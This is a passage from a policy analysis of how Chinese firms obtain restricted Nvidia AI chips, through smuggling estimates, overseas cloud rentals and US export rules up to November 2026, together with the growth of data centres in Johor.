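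Some companies arrange their own smuggling without these vendors. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of the chips pass through the visible market, and dividing 120,000 by 0.82 gives 146,000. The full model produces higher totals because a few very large vendors can outweigh many small ones. One seller reportedly moved almost $400 million worth of chips in three months. Epoch AI also assumes that vendors' sales are partly correlated, since treating them as independent would understate the uncertainty in the total. The resale model's median estimate through 2025 is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

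Epoch AI combines the models by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to the diversion model. The combined median is 660,000, although a weighted average of 530,000 and 700,000 that favours the lower figure would be under 615,000. The median is higher because both models allow for occasional very high totals, and averaging the draws pulls the middle of the distribution upwards.

Averaging the two models also narrows the range, perhaps too much. The blend's lower bound of 290,000 is higher than either model's. That would be justified if the models' errors were unrelated, but both rely partly on the same newspaper investigations, and several cases appear in both sets of evidence. If the models are rival answers to the same question, the lower bound should lie between 180,000 and 230,000, and the upper bound between 1.6 and 2.3 million.

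The allegation of 240,000 chips came out seven months after this estimate. Even if it is true, it need not raise the central figure, because most of the estimated total was already undetected smuggling, and a new case moves chips from the undetected part to the detected part. But it would make the bottom of the range hard to defend, because adding 240,000 H100e to three-quarters of the Supermicro figure gives about 346,000, provided the chips arrived before 2026 and the two networks were separate.

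These totals imply that smuggling replaced roughly 12% of the computing the rules removed, if China would otherwise have acquired 26% of the world's stock, matching its share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e is about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a stock of around 22 million. China's 26% would have been 5.7 million. Across Epoch AI's range, the share replaced by smuggling would be 5% to 28%. As with the estimate for weaker chips, the result depends as much on the assumption about China's share as on the count of chips.

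### Other estimates and trade records

CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips into China during 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock sellers described implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers that data patchy and probably unreliable.

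An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, later extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI converts all three sets of figures to H100e, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |

Much of the difference comes from the type of chip. For 2024, CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips were older A100s, while Epoch AI assumed that about 83% were H100s or H200s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were from the newer Blackwell generation. The estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's resale model also borrows from CNAS.

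Customs records provide a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap if exporters hid the servers from Malaysian customs but importers declared them in China, where they had less to fear.

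In Epoch AI's list of cases, the alleged Supermicro diversion works out at about $17,700 per H100e, and the chips that reportedly reached China during the H20 ban at about $22,700. At those prices, the missing $3.2 billion would represent roughly 140,000 to 180,000 H100e, or between a fifth and a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate.

Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as one country recording goods in transit when the other doesn't. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. On the other hand, the comparison misses chips that took other routes or crossed the Chinese border under a false description. It supports the view that smuggling runs to billions of dollars, but it can't show whether the total is closer to 300,000 H100e or a million.

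### Prices and speed

Epoch AI says restricted chips could resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's original price. It lists three large deals with reported resale prices.

| H100-class chips in the deal | Original price | Resale price | Resale price per chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $50 million | $103 million | $51,500 | 2.1 |
| 2,400 | Not given | $120 million | $50,000 | |
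| 4,800 | $180 million | $230 million | $47,900 | 1.3 |

Buyers paid close to $50,000 per chip in all three deals. The ratios of resale price to original price differ mainly because the original prices differ ($25,000 per chip in one deal and $37,500 in another), so the resale price is probably the more reliable figure. All three deals involved Hopper-generation chips or their equivalent, so they don't show what a smuggled Blackwell chip costs.

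Smuggling raises the cost of a working data centre by a smaller proportion than the cost of the chips, since it doesn't raise the price of land, buildings or power equipment. Servers and networking make up about two-thirds of the cost in Epoch AI's US model. If that part costs 1.5 to 2 times as much, the whole data centre costs about 1.3 to 1.7 times as much. On similar assumptions, matching an Nvidia cluster with Huawei's chips costs about 2.2 times as much as buying the Nvidia cluster at normal prices.

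Some evidence also suggests that the higher purchase price did not make computing scarce for Chinese users. CNAS cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Rents also depend on local demand, electricity prices and spare capacity, so they aren't a direct measure of the price of smuggled chips.

Large-scale smuggling took more than a year to develop. The controls began in October 2022, and CNAS judged in late 2023 that volumes were still relatively low. By the summer of 2024, reporters were finding dozens of vendors. The tighter rules of October 2023 probably contributed to the growth in smuggling, because they blocked the H800 and gave buyers more reason to look for other sources.

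Established smuggling networks could respond to new restrictions within weeks. When the United States stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, more than $1 billion worth of chips reportedly reached China illegally in about three months. Epoch AI estimates that this was 24,000 chips, equivalent to 44,000 H100s, many of them B200s, which are far more powerful than the H20.

The $1 billion shows that smugglers could deliver chips at this rate during the ban, but not how many of those chips would have arrived without it. Epoch AI assigns a third of its 2024 total, about 52,000 H100e, to the last three months of that year. That is more than the amount reported during the ban. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Epoch AI's is an estimate that includes undetected chips and the other covers only what the Financial Times could document.

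### What limits smuggling

Smugglers have plenty of chips to divert. If they smuggled as much computing power in 2026 as Epoch AI thinks they did in 2025, they would need about 2% of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Nvidia is expected to make. Smuggling is limited instead by how much intermediaries can order without arousing suspicion and by what buyers can do with the hardware.

Smuggled chips are hard to maintain because asking Nvidia or the server manufacturer for repairs reveals where the machine is. The company has to find unofficial repairers and spare parts instead. This matters most in a large training cluster, where a single failure can interrupt training, whereas a company serving a chatbot can send its users to another machine. Being smuggled therefore probably makes chips less useful for training than for serving, although there seem to be no published measurements of how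 often smuggled chips fail or how long they stay out of use.

Deal size also limits smuggling. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At that rate, the 100,000-chip cluster in the worked example would take at least 330 orders. Larger orders attract attention. The $120 million order was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia's staff, according to a press report that Epoch AI quotes.

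A developer can train a strong model with fewer than 100,000 chips. The 4,800 chips in the largest of the three deals could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at 40% of peak speed. Three such deals would provide nearly enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations in 200 days. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A cloud company acting as a front can also obtain far more chips at once, as the Megaspeed allegations illustrate. Cluster size is therefore a serious obstacle to matching the largest American data centres, but a much weaker one to training a single capable model.

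Enforcement has been poorly funded compared with the trade it is meant to stop. CNAS calculated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made about $140 million from just three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had $55 million a year to enforce export controls. The bureau's whole budget was $191 million, and the White House had asked Congress for $313 million for 2026. CNAS argued that an increase would probably pay for itself, since several known cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million.

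Transit countries have also begun to act. Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 for exporting or transshipping high-performance American chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US senator urges help for Malaysia to curb chip smuggling* (2025). In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers with AI chips worth S$16.7 million (about US$13 million), according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another seizure in October.

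Together these two seizures total about $25 million, less than 1% of the two-year gap in the trade data. Seizures may matter more for the information they give investigators than for the chips they stop. By November Malaysia was working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that in the same month BIS began requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. This requirement brings the first sale in the chain under BIS's control.

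Checking where chips are after their sale would address the problem more directly. CNAS recommends software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China. One way is to time how long the chip takes to answer a trusted server nearby. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip can't be more than about 150 kilometres away. BIS could make regular checks a condition of export licences. If a chip stopped answering, inspectors would have a reason to visit, and they could use its serial number to find the company that had bought it.

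Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence, a tool to help detect smuggling by identifying where chips are. Its usefulness depends on whether owners have to run it, since a smuggler would turn off a voluntary tool. It also can't locate hardware that is already in China and never reports to anyone. And because it checks only the chip's location, a server that stays in Malaysia will pass even if the company using it is in Beijing.

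## Renting restricted chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent Nvidia's best chips over a network, including chips that nobody was allowed to sell it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls this a path of least resistance for restricted companies. The renter gets fast chips and familiar software without the risks of smuggling, and someone else supplies the electricity and the building.

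The gap came from the export rules of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which cover the movement of goods, software and technical information. In January 2009, BIS issued an opinion that supplying computing capacity through a cloud falls outside these rules, and it repeated that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So when BIS restricted the A100 in 2022, it restricted shipments of the chip but not its use over a network.

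Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that BIS could have controlled rentals indirectly by attaching conditions to export licences for chips going to foreign data centres. It generally chose not to. Its powers over data centres inside the United States were weaker still, because a sale from Nvidia to an American company in Texas is not an export. Tan thinks the inaction may have been partly deliberate, since it kept customers for American firms, let Washington see some of what Chinese companies were doing, and left a further restriction available for later.

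### Who owns the chips and who uses them

A Chinese developer can rent chips from a large American cloud company, either in the United States or at one of the cloud company's foreign sites. There is little public evidence of rentals inside the United States. Tan suspects that they happen but that Chinese companies prefer other countries, where American agencies have less power to collect intelligence. For rentals abroad, the consultancy SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the largest customer of the American cloud company Oracle.

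Regional operators also rent out parts of their data centres. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to Tan. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train AI systems for finance and science.

In other cases an operator buys restricted chips mainly to serve one Chinese tenant. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian company, to install about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, and ByteDance would not own it. Reuters adds that Aolani was operating only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time, so the deal would increase its stock roughly 25-fold.

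The table converts these deals to H100e, counting each B200 as about 2.25 H100e, and shows how long each cluster would take to complete a run of 10^26 operations at 40% of peak speed.

| Customer | Location or operator | Chips | H100e | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | About 5,200 | About 18 months |
| Tencent | Japanese provider | 15,000 B200s | About 34,000 | About 85 days |
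| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | About 81,000 | About 36 days |

INF Tech's cluster could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in a little over three weeks. Finishing 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100e, less than six times as many as INF Tech had. Tan reports an argument that the cluster is orders of magnitude too small to train a new frontier model, which seems too strong.

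ByteDance has a much larger project in Thailand, but it is less clear whether that project involves restricted chips. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that the Thai government approved a TikTok infrastructure project worth 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion) this year. The money is for servers in general, and many of them may store videos or run TikTok's ordinary services. Counting the whole sum as spending on AI chips would greatly overstate ByteDance's AI computing there.

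Developers could rent restricted chips abroad almost at once, because foreign cloud companies already had them. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes an early case in which iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, used A100s through cloud providers and other third parties. Clusters built for one tenant take longer, because someone has to find a site, power and finance.

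The premium for renting abroad looks small. Tencent would pay about $3.00 per chip-hour if its deal ran for three years and about $1.80 if it ran for five. In reporting its training cost, DeepSeek assumed a price of about $2 an hour for the H800, which is less than half as fast as a B200. This is only a rough comparison, because rental prices change quickly and Tencent's contract may include other services. Still, it shows no sign of the 1.5 to 2 times mark-up that buyers reportedly pay for smuggled chips. Renting also spreads the cost over years, which helps a developer that is short of capital.

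### How much computing China rents

No public register records who rents AI chips, and cloud companies don't publish the nationality of their customers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, therefore worked out a ceiling and a floor. The ceiling starts with Epoch AI's estimate that chip companies sold about 20 million H100e between 2022 and the end of 2025, and removes the chips that Chinese companies could not be renting:

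- Taking out sales to China and to companies that do not run clouds leaves about 16 million.
- Taking out the computing that cloud companies set aside for American AI labs leaves about 11 million.
- Sorting through Nvidia's remaining customers brings the total down to about 9 million.

King adds up the Chinese rentals reported by journalists and companies and gets a minimum of about 670,000 H100 equivalents. If the reports are accurate, King thinks the true figure is probably close to this minimum. ChinaTalk's analysts estimated about 1 million using a simulation.

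The ceiling measures path capacity, the most that Chinese companies could rent if they outbid every other customer. It is a poor guide to what China uses, because it includes chips that banks, drug companies and others already rent. The floor is more informative, but it could be too low because journalists miss deals, or too high because their reports often describe clusters that an operator has planned and may not have switched on.

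King calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud computing could raise China's AI computing by more than 60%. If those rentals came to 670,000 H100e, that implies China had about 1.1 million of its own. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies about 2 million, in which case the same rentals would add only about a third. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino estimates that China would need about 2.8 million H100e to train and serve its models. Corvino suggests that such a figure could help reveal how much Chinese companies rent, since rented chips meet demand without being in China. But Corvino acknowledges a good deal of guesswork, and an error of 25% would be about as large as King's minimum of 670,000.

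By the earlier estimate, the chip rules removed about 5.7 million H100e. Rentals of 670,000 would have restored about 12% of that, and 1 million about 18%. These chips stay outside China, so they should not overlap with Epoch AI's count of smuggled chips. But the same company can rent out some chips abroad and smuggle others into China, as US officials suspect Megaspeed of doing, and an analyst who can't locate its servers may count rented chips as smuggled or smuggled chips as rented.

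### Whether rented chips are used for training

Training appears to be a major use of rented chips. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, also describes Chinese companies using data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand to train models. Neither source gives the split of chip-hours between training and serving users.

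Distance is only a small obstacle to training on chips abroad. During training, the chips exchange data constantly with each other and very little with the developer's office. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a developer could send 15 trillion pieces of text at 4 bytes each, or 60 terabytes, in about 13 hours. Downloading a finished model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's V3, would take about nine minutes at one byte per parameter. Video data would take far longer to send, but a developer could still send it before the run began.

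Developers can also serve models from a data centre 4,000 kilometres away. A signal through optical fibre takes about 40 milliseconds to get there and back, which a person typing to a chatbot would hardly notice.

China's own law may be a bigger constraint. Companies must undergo a security review before sending abroad data that the state considers important, or personal information about large numbers of people. Exporting hospital records or Chinese users' chatbot conversations would cause problems, though text from the public web probably causes few. This favours training abroad on public data and serving Chinese customers at home, perhaps on Huawei chips. ByteDance's reported plans for its Malaysian cluster fit that division, since it wanted the cluster for research outside China and to meet growing demand from customers worldwide. There seem to be no published figures on how often the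 data rules have prevented a training run.

Long contracts also suit training because they give a developer the same large block of chips for months at a time, which hourly rental does not guarantee. According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of the coming capacity in South-East Asia for five to seven years. But such contracts commit the developer to hardware that will be outdated before they end, and to an operator that depends on American suppliers. A rule change in Washington can put the operator's future chips at risk despite the contract.

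### The 2023 rule and the guidance of May 2026

BIS first dealt with the simplest workaround, in which a Chinese company buys chips through a subsidiary abroad. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The same applies to Macau and the other countries in BIS's Country Group D:5, which are under American arms embargoes.

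The 2023 rule explains why the Aolani deal was a rental. A ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia would have needed a licence to receive 36,000 B200s, but a Malaysian data centre owned by someone else did not, and its owner could rent every chip to ByteDance. The rule therefore changed who owned the chips without necessarily reducing the computing that Chinese companies used.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone further by requiring licences almost worldwide and limiting how many chips most countries could import. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts the basic limit at 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, would have exceeded that limit by itself. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

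Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) explains that the announcement left companies unsure whether BIS was still enforcing the 2023 licence requirement for some chips, because the Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement into a different part of the regulations. For about a year, an exporter might have believed that it could sell those chips directly to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

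On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the licence requirement had applied since November 2023 and still did. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, note that BIS let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using and servicing the chips they had until further notice, though it didn't define the term. This concession suggests that BIS expected some installed chips to have been sent without a required licence.

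The guidance still concerned who received the chips, so a Chinese company could rent from an unrelated operator as freely in June 2026 as in 2023. But BIS had added one risk for operators. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* notes that BIS could blacklist a foreign company for training, on a Chinese company's behalf, models that might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if no one had violated an export rule.

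### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 BIS published the text of a rule that directly covers renting, and the rule took effect three days later. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that, unusually, BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, adds that the government used its powers under a 2018 export law to skip the usual public comment before the rule took effect. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, while the rule is in force.

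The central provision of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips abroad if the sender knows that a data centre will use them to supply, directly or indirectly, a "significant volume" of computing to a Chinese-headquartered company. BIS will judge applications case by case. The requirement also applies if the chips' use changes later. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local banks and then starts renting them to a Chinese developer, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point.

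A significant volume means more than 12 million aggregate TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or about 340 B200s, which would fit in five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. A data centre with 760 H100s would cost around $38 million at the earlier figure of $50,000 per chip and would draw about a megawatt. The INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance clusters are all several times too large to escape. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that operators must count computing across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work as a single whole. They can't avoid the threshold simply by dividing a cluster between two buildings.

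The threshold is low compared with the largest training runs but still allows useful work. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s could perform about 5 × 10^24 operations in 200 days, a twentieth of 10^26. They could repeat DeepSeek V3's final training run in about five months.

BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, no matter who will use them. It considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if they or their suppliers meet reporting duties, which Stan describes as monthly. The exemption covers only the country licences, so an American cloud company that supplies a large volume of computing to ByteDance from Malaysia would still come under the data-centre provision.

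Data centres that were already supplying Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Under the rule, those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". BIS's main threat is to their future chip purchases, and it does not order them to cut off customers on that date. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge.

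The data-centre licence does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as software that selects videos on a social network or products in an online shop. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. This may be a large exemption for ByteDance, because recommending videos is TikTok's main business.

### Early effects

Nvidia responded within days. *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (Bonifacic, 2026) covered the first reports on 26 November. Two days later, an industry source told Yicai Global that Nvidia had told partners including Dell and Supermicro that it was temporarily halting server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

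Lenders have also become cautious. Yicai Global reports that when a company with a Malaysian data centre and many Chinese clients asked to extend its loans, the lenders delayed the process to run more checks. Such a delay can slow construction even if BIS eventually grants the licence, because operators borrow against the rent they expect from customers.

These reports concern new chips and new buildings. Nothing so far shows that Chinese companies have lost access to clusters already running, and the 90-day period makes an immediate loss unlikely. The evidence is less than three weeks old and comes largely from unnamed people in the industry. It is too early to tell whether this is a lasting withdrawal or a pause while Nvidia works out its licence applications.

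If the pause lasts, operators in the region will have to find other customers or other chips. A data-centre specialist quoted by Yicai Global expects them to try both, including Chinese AI chips, though these need time to mature. Chinese chips are also hard to get, because Huawei makes few and Chinese companies want them at home. Another Yicai Global source expects China's internet companies to build with domestic servers next year, even if progress is slower and returns are lower.

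Moving to another country is less effective for avoiding the data-centre provision than for avoiding an ordinary shipping rule, because the provision applies worldwide. An operator in Japan needs no country licence to receive chips, but it still needs a licence to rent a large cluster to Tencent. Operators there do face less scrutiny in advance. In Malaysia, an operator that isn't American must apply before any advanced chip arrives, while in Japan the requirement depends on what the exporter knows about the eventual users.

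### Objections to the rule

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for its choice. Having a large data-centre or electronics industry does not show that a country tolerates smuggling. The objection is fairly weak for Malaysia and Singapore, given the criminal cases and the gap in trade records between Malaysia and China. It is stronger for Brazil, which hardly appears in the published smuggling cases. BIS can add other countries if the trade moves, but exporters have little way of predicting which will be next.

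Bureaucracy Times also asks whether better enforcement of existing rules would have achieved as much as new licences. It might have for smuggling, but BIS had no rule against renting before November.

The new rule will be difficult to enforce. Tan, writing before it appeared, noted that Chinese companies can use shell companies, disguise where they are connecting from, and spread their work over several clusters. The US Government Accountability Office has found that hardware controls alone already stretch BIS, so most of the checking will fall to cloud companies. The threshold makes this more manageable because they can ignore thousands of small customers and examine the few that rent hundreds of chips. Tan similarly recommended checks on known blacklisted companies and audits of anyone who exceeds a set amount of computing.

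The cost of those checks may push foreign operators to use Chinese chips and adopt Chinese technical standards. The shortage of Chinese chips probably limits this risk for the next year or two. It could become serious later, because the South-East Asian market for leased data-centre space will grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over five to seven years, according to a forecast cited by Tan.

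Another objection is that the United States can cut off China's cloud access by surprise only once, and that doing so would hurt China most when its AI had become an urgent threat. Cutting it off early gives Chinese companies more time to build their own supply, and it also risks retaliation. When the United States extended export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and both governments then suspended their measures for a year.

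Supporters of restricting rentals answer that banning the sale of a chip while allowing its rental is inconsistent, and that a restriction held in reserve does nothing to stop Chinese companies from training models in the meantime. They also argue that allowing rentals weakened Washington's position in negotiating chip sales, because a company that can rent a Blackwell in Malaysia has little reason to accept strict conditions for buying an older H200. This argument seems sound for training, where a rented chip is nearly as good as an owned one. The case for waiting until a restriction is urgent depends on Washington recognising the urgency before Chinese developers have trained the models that create it.

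### Paths the rule leaves open

Small rentals remain legal. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, 7,000 in all. It would struggle to train one large model across ten unlinked sites, but it could run experiments, generate training data or serve customers. This is useful to a developer that has enough chips at home for its main training run but not for its other work.

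Developers can also exploit the exemption for recommender systems, because the same chips can recommend videos in the evening and train a language model overnight. That change of use requires a licence, but enforcing the requirement depends on somebody noticing the change, and Tan reports that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what their customers run. An operator could look for the change by comparing a customer's electricity use and network traffic with what a recommender system normally needs, though a determined customer might disguise both.

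A Chinese start-up may also fall outside the rule if its founders move the whole company to Singapore, because the rule depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. BIS requires data centres to look for direct or indirect Chinese ownership and control, which should catch a nominal move. A real move is harder to classify, and may even serve the rule's purpose if the company's work and staff also leave China.

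The largest opening is probably in the United States. The data-centre licence applies when someone exports chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. Nvidia does none of these when it sells chips to an American cloud company for use in Texas, and Wiley notes that the rule, as written, does not entirely overturn BIS's old position that cloud computing isn't an export. A Chinese developer that loses its cluster in Malaysia may therefore be able to rent one in Texas.

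Tan predicted this shift if Washington restricted only foreign data centres. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate both by treating remote access as an export. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but an earlier version stalled in the Senate in 2024. Until such a law passes, the main deterrent to Chinese companies renting in the United States is the prospect of surveillance. American intelligence agencies can already require cloud providers to hand over information about foreign customers abroad, and a developer may not want its training methods on a server those agencies can reach.

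## Moving data centres away from power limits

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they were straining its power grid. Since then Johor, the Malaysian state across a one-kilometre causeway, has gone from almost no running data centre capacity to about as much as Singapore. Chinese companies rent some of the data centres there. This shift is the best-documented case of developers moving away from a limit on power, but American chip controls and Malaysian tax policy also drew builders to Johor.

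### What moves easily and what takes time

A training run needs chips, electricity and a network connection, but, as with rented chips, its distance from users matters little. Some developers have managed without a fast connection. BeBeez's *The past, present, and future of Johor* (2025) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese AI companies flew suitcases of hard drives to Malaysia to train models there.

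Work that needs quick responses is harder to move. According to the consultancy DC Byte, cited in W.Media's *Johor still dominates growth story in SIJORI* (2025), Singapore is still the region's main location for services that can't tolerate delay, while the largest cloud companies prefer Johor for big new sites. A power limit in one city therefore probably pushes out training before services such as a bank's payment systems.

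Moving is slow because the developer has to find land, get permits, connect to the grid and put up the building. The grid connection often takes longest. In Peninsular Malaysia the usual wait is 36 to 48 months, according to BeBeez. In August 2023 the electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, launched a scheme to cut this to 12 months for data centres. Construction can be quicker: W.Media's *Johor data centers 99% taken up* (2025) gives build times of 9 to 11 months for operators that use prefabricated parts, and one operator in Johor has an eight-month schedule.

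A data centre in Johor with a fast-track connection could open about a year after the developer has land and permits, if the developer builds while the utility lays the cables. If construction has to wait for the connection, the total is just under two years. With an ordinary connection, it is three to four years, however fast the builders work. Huawei took about 20 months at Horinger, from clearing the land to running the first building. The property consultancy JLL estimates that 57% of data-centre projects worldwide ran at least three months late in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026).

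Given these times, a short pause may not cause much relocation. A developer that expects a pause to end after a year will often do better to wait than to start again elsewhere. A company that already has a second site with power can switch much faster. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons described operators buying land in Johor in 2024 ahead of demand.

### Singapore's moratorium and Johor's growth

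Singapore stopped granting permits for new data centres without passing a law against them. The government acknowledged the moratorium only in late 2020, in a short statement to a newspaper. It lifted the moratorium in 2022 but has rationed new capacity since. In May 2024 it promised at least 300 MW more in the near term, as Linklaters reports, and in 2026 it provisionally awarded 200 MW.

The table shows Johor's data centre capacity in megawatts over the same period. Property consultancies count different sets of buildings, so small differences between rows mean little.

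| Date | Running | Under construction | Planned | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2021 | 10 | | | DC Byte |
| End of 2023 | At least 75 (inferred) | | | Cushman & Wakefield |
| Mid-2024 | 231 | 434 | 1,232 | Cushman & Wakefield |
| End of 2024 | 397 | 899, including planned | | Knight Frank |
| Mid-2025 | 487 | 324 | About 4,800 | DC Byte |
| Mid-2026 | 1,110 | 602 | 2,486 | Cushman & Wakefield |

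The first figure comes from W.Media's *Johor* (2024). The figure for the end of 2023 is an inference from Cushman & Wakefield's *Asia Pacific Data Centre H1 2024 Update* (2024), which says that Malaysia's running capacity rose 80% in six months, or by about 156 MW, to 350 MW, mainly because of Johor. Johor had 75 MW at the end of 2023 if all of that increase was in the state, and more if some was elsewhere. Knight Frank's count for the end of 2024 appears in *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, the economic research office that serves South-East Asia, China, Japan and South Korea.

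Johor now has almost exactly as much operating data-centre capacity as Singapore, which has 1,118 MW by Knight Frank's count. But five years after Singapore's moratorium on new data centres began, Johor had only 231 MW. Nearly four-fifths of its current capacity has opened since then.

The figures for planned capacity are much less reliable. Knight Frank gives a pipeline of 8,542 MW for 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026), which is 2.8 times Cushman & Wakefield's total for sites planned and under construction. Consultancies differ in how they treat early-stage projects, which may have land but no power, or power but no land. Cushman & Wakefield's stricter count has been a fairly good guide. In mid-2024 the firm listed 1,666 MW as planned or under construction, and Johor's running capacity grew by 879 MW over the next two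 years, a little over half the listed amount.

Not all of this capacity is for AI. Of the 260 MW leased in Johor in the first half of 2025, social media companies took 61% and AI accounted for the rest. If all 1,110 MW powered the latest Nvidia or Amazon chips, at the ratios Epoch AI finds in large American data centres, it would support roughly 0.9 to 1.3 million H100e, but the real total is probably far lower.

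### How much of the growth Singapore caused

A Reuters article carried by AsiaOne describes Johor as the $35 billion beneficiary of Singapore's moratorium. A Malaysian tax scheme that began in 2022 could also explain much of that investment. By March 2025, Malaysia had approved 21 data-centre projects worth $24.4 billion under it, according to BeBeez. The scheme lets new operators deduct 60% or 100% of their capital spending as an extra tax allowance, or pay a reduced tax rate. The two sums cover different areas and periods, but they must overlap heavily. Neither shows what companies would have done without the moratorium or the tax scheme.

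Chinese demand is a third explanation. DC Byte's *Data Centres in Johor* (2024) attributes 69% of Johor's running capacity in early 2024 to Bridge Data Centres and 23% to GDS, a Chinese operator. Bridge belongs to a group with Chinese origins and American owners. Knight Frank says Bridge and DayOne, another leading operator, can build quickly and cheaply because they use Chinese supply chains, and they cater to Chinese customers who want to move in fast. DayOne has worked with Oracle to provide capacity to ByteDance. AMRO says the technological split between the United States and China made Malaysia attractive as neutral ground for both.

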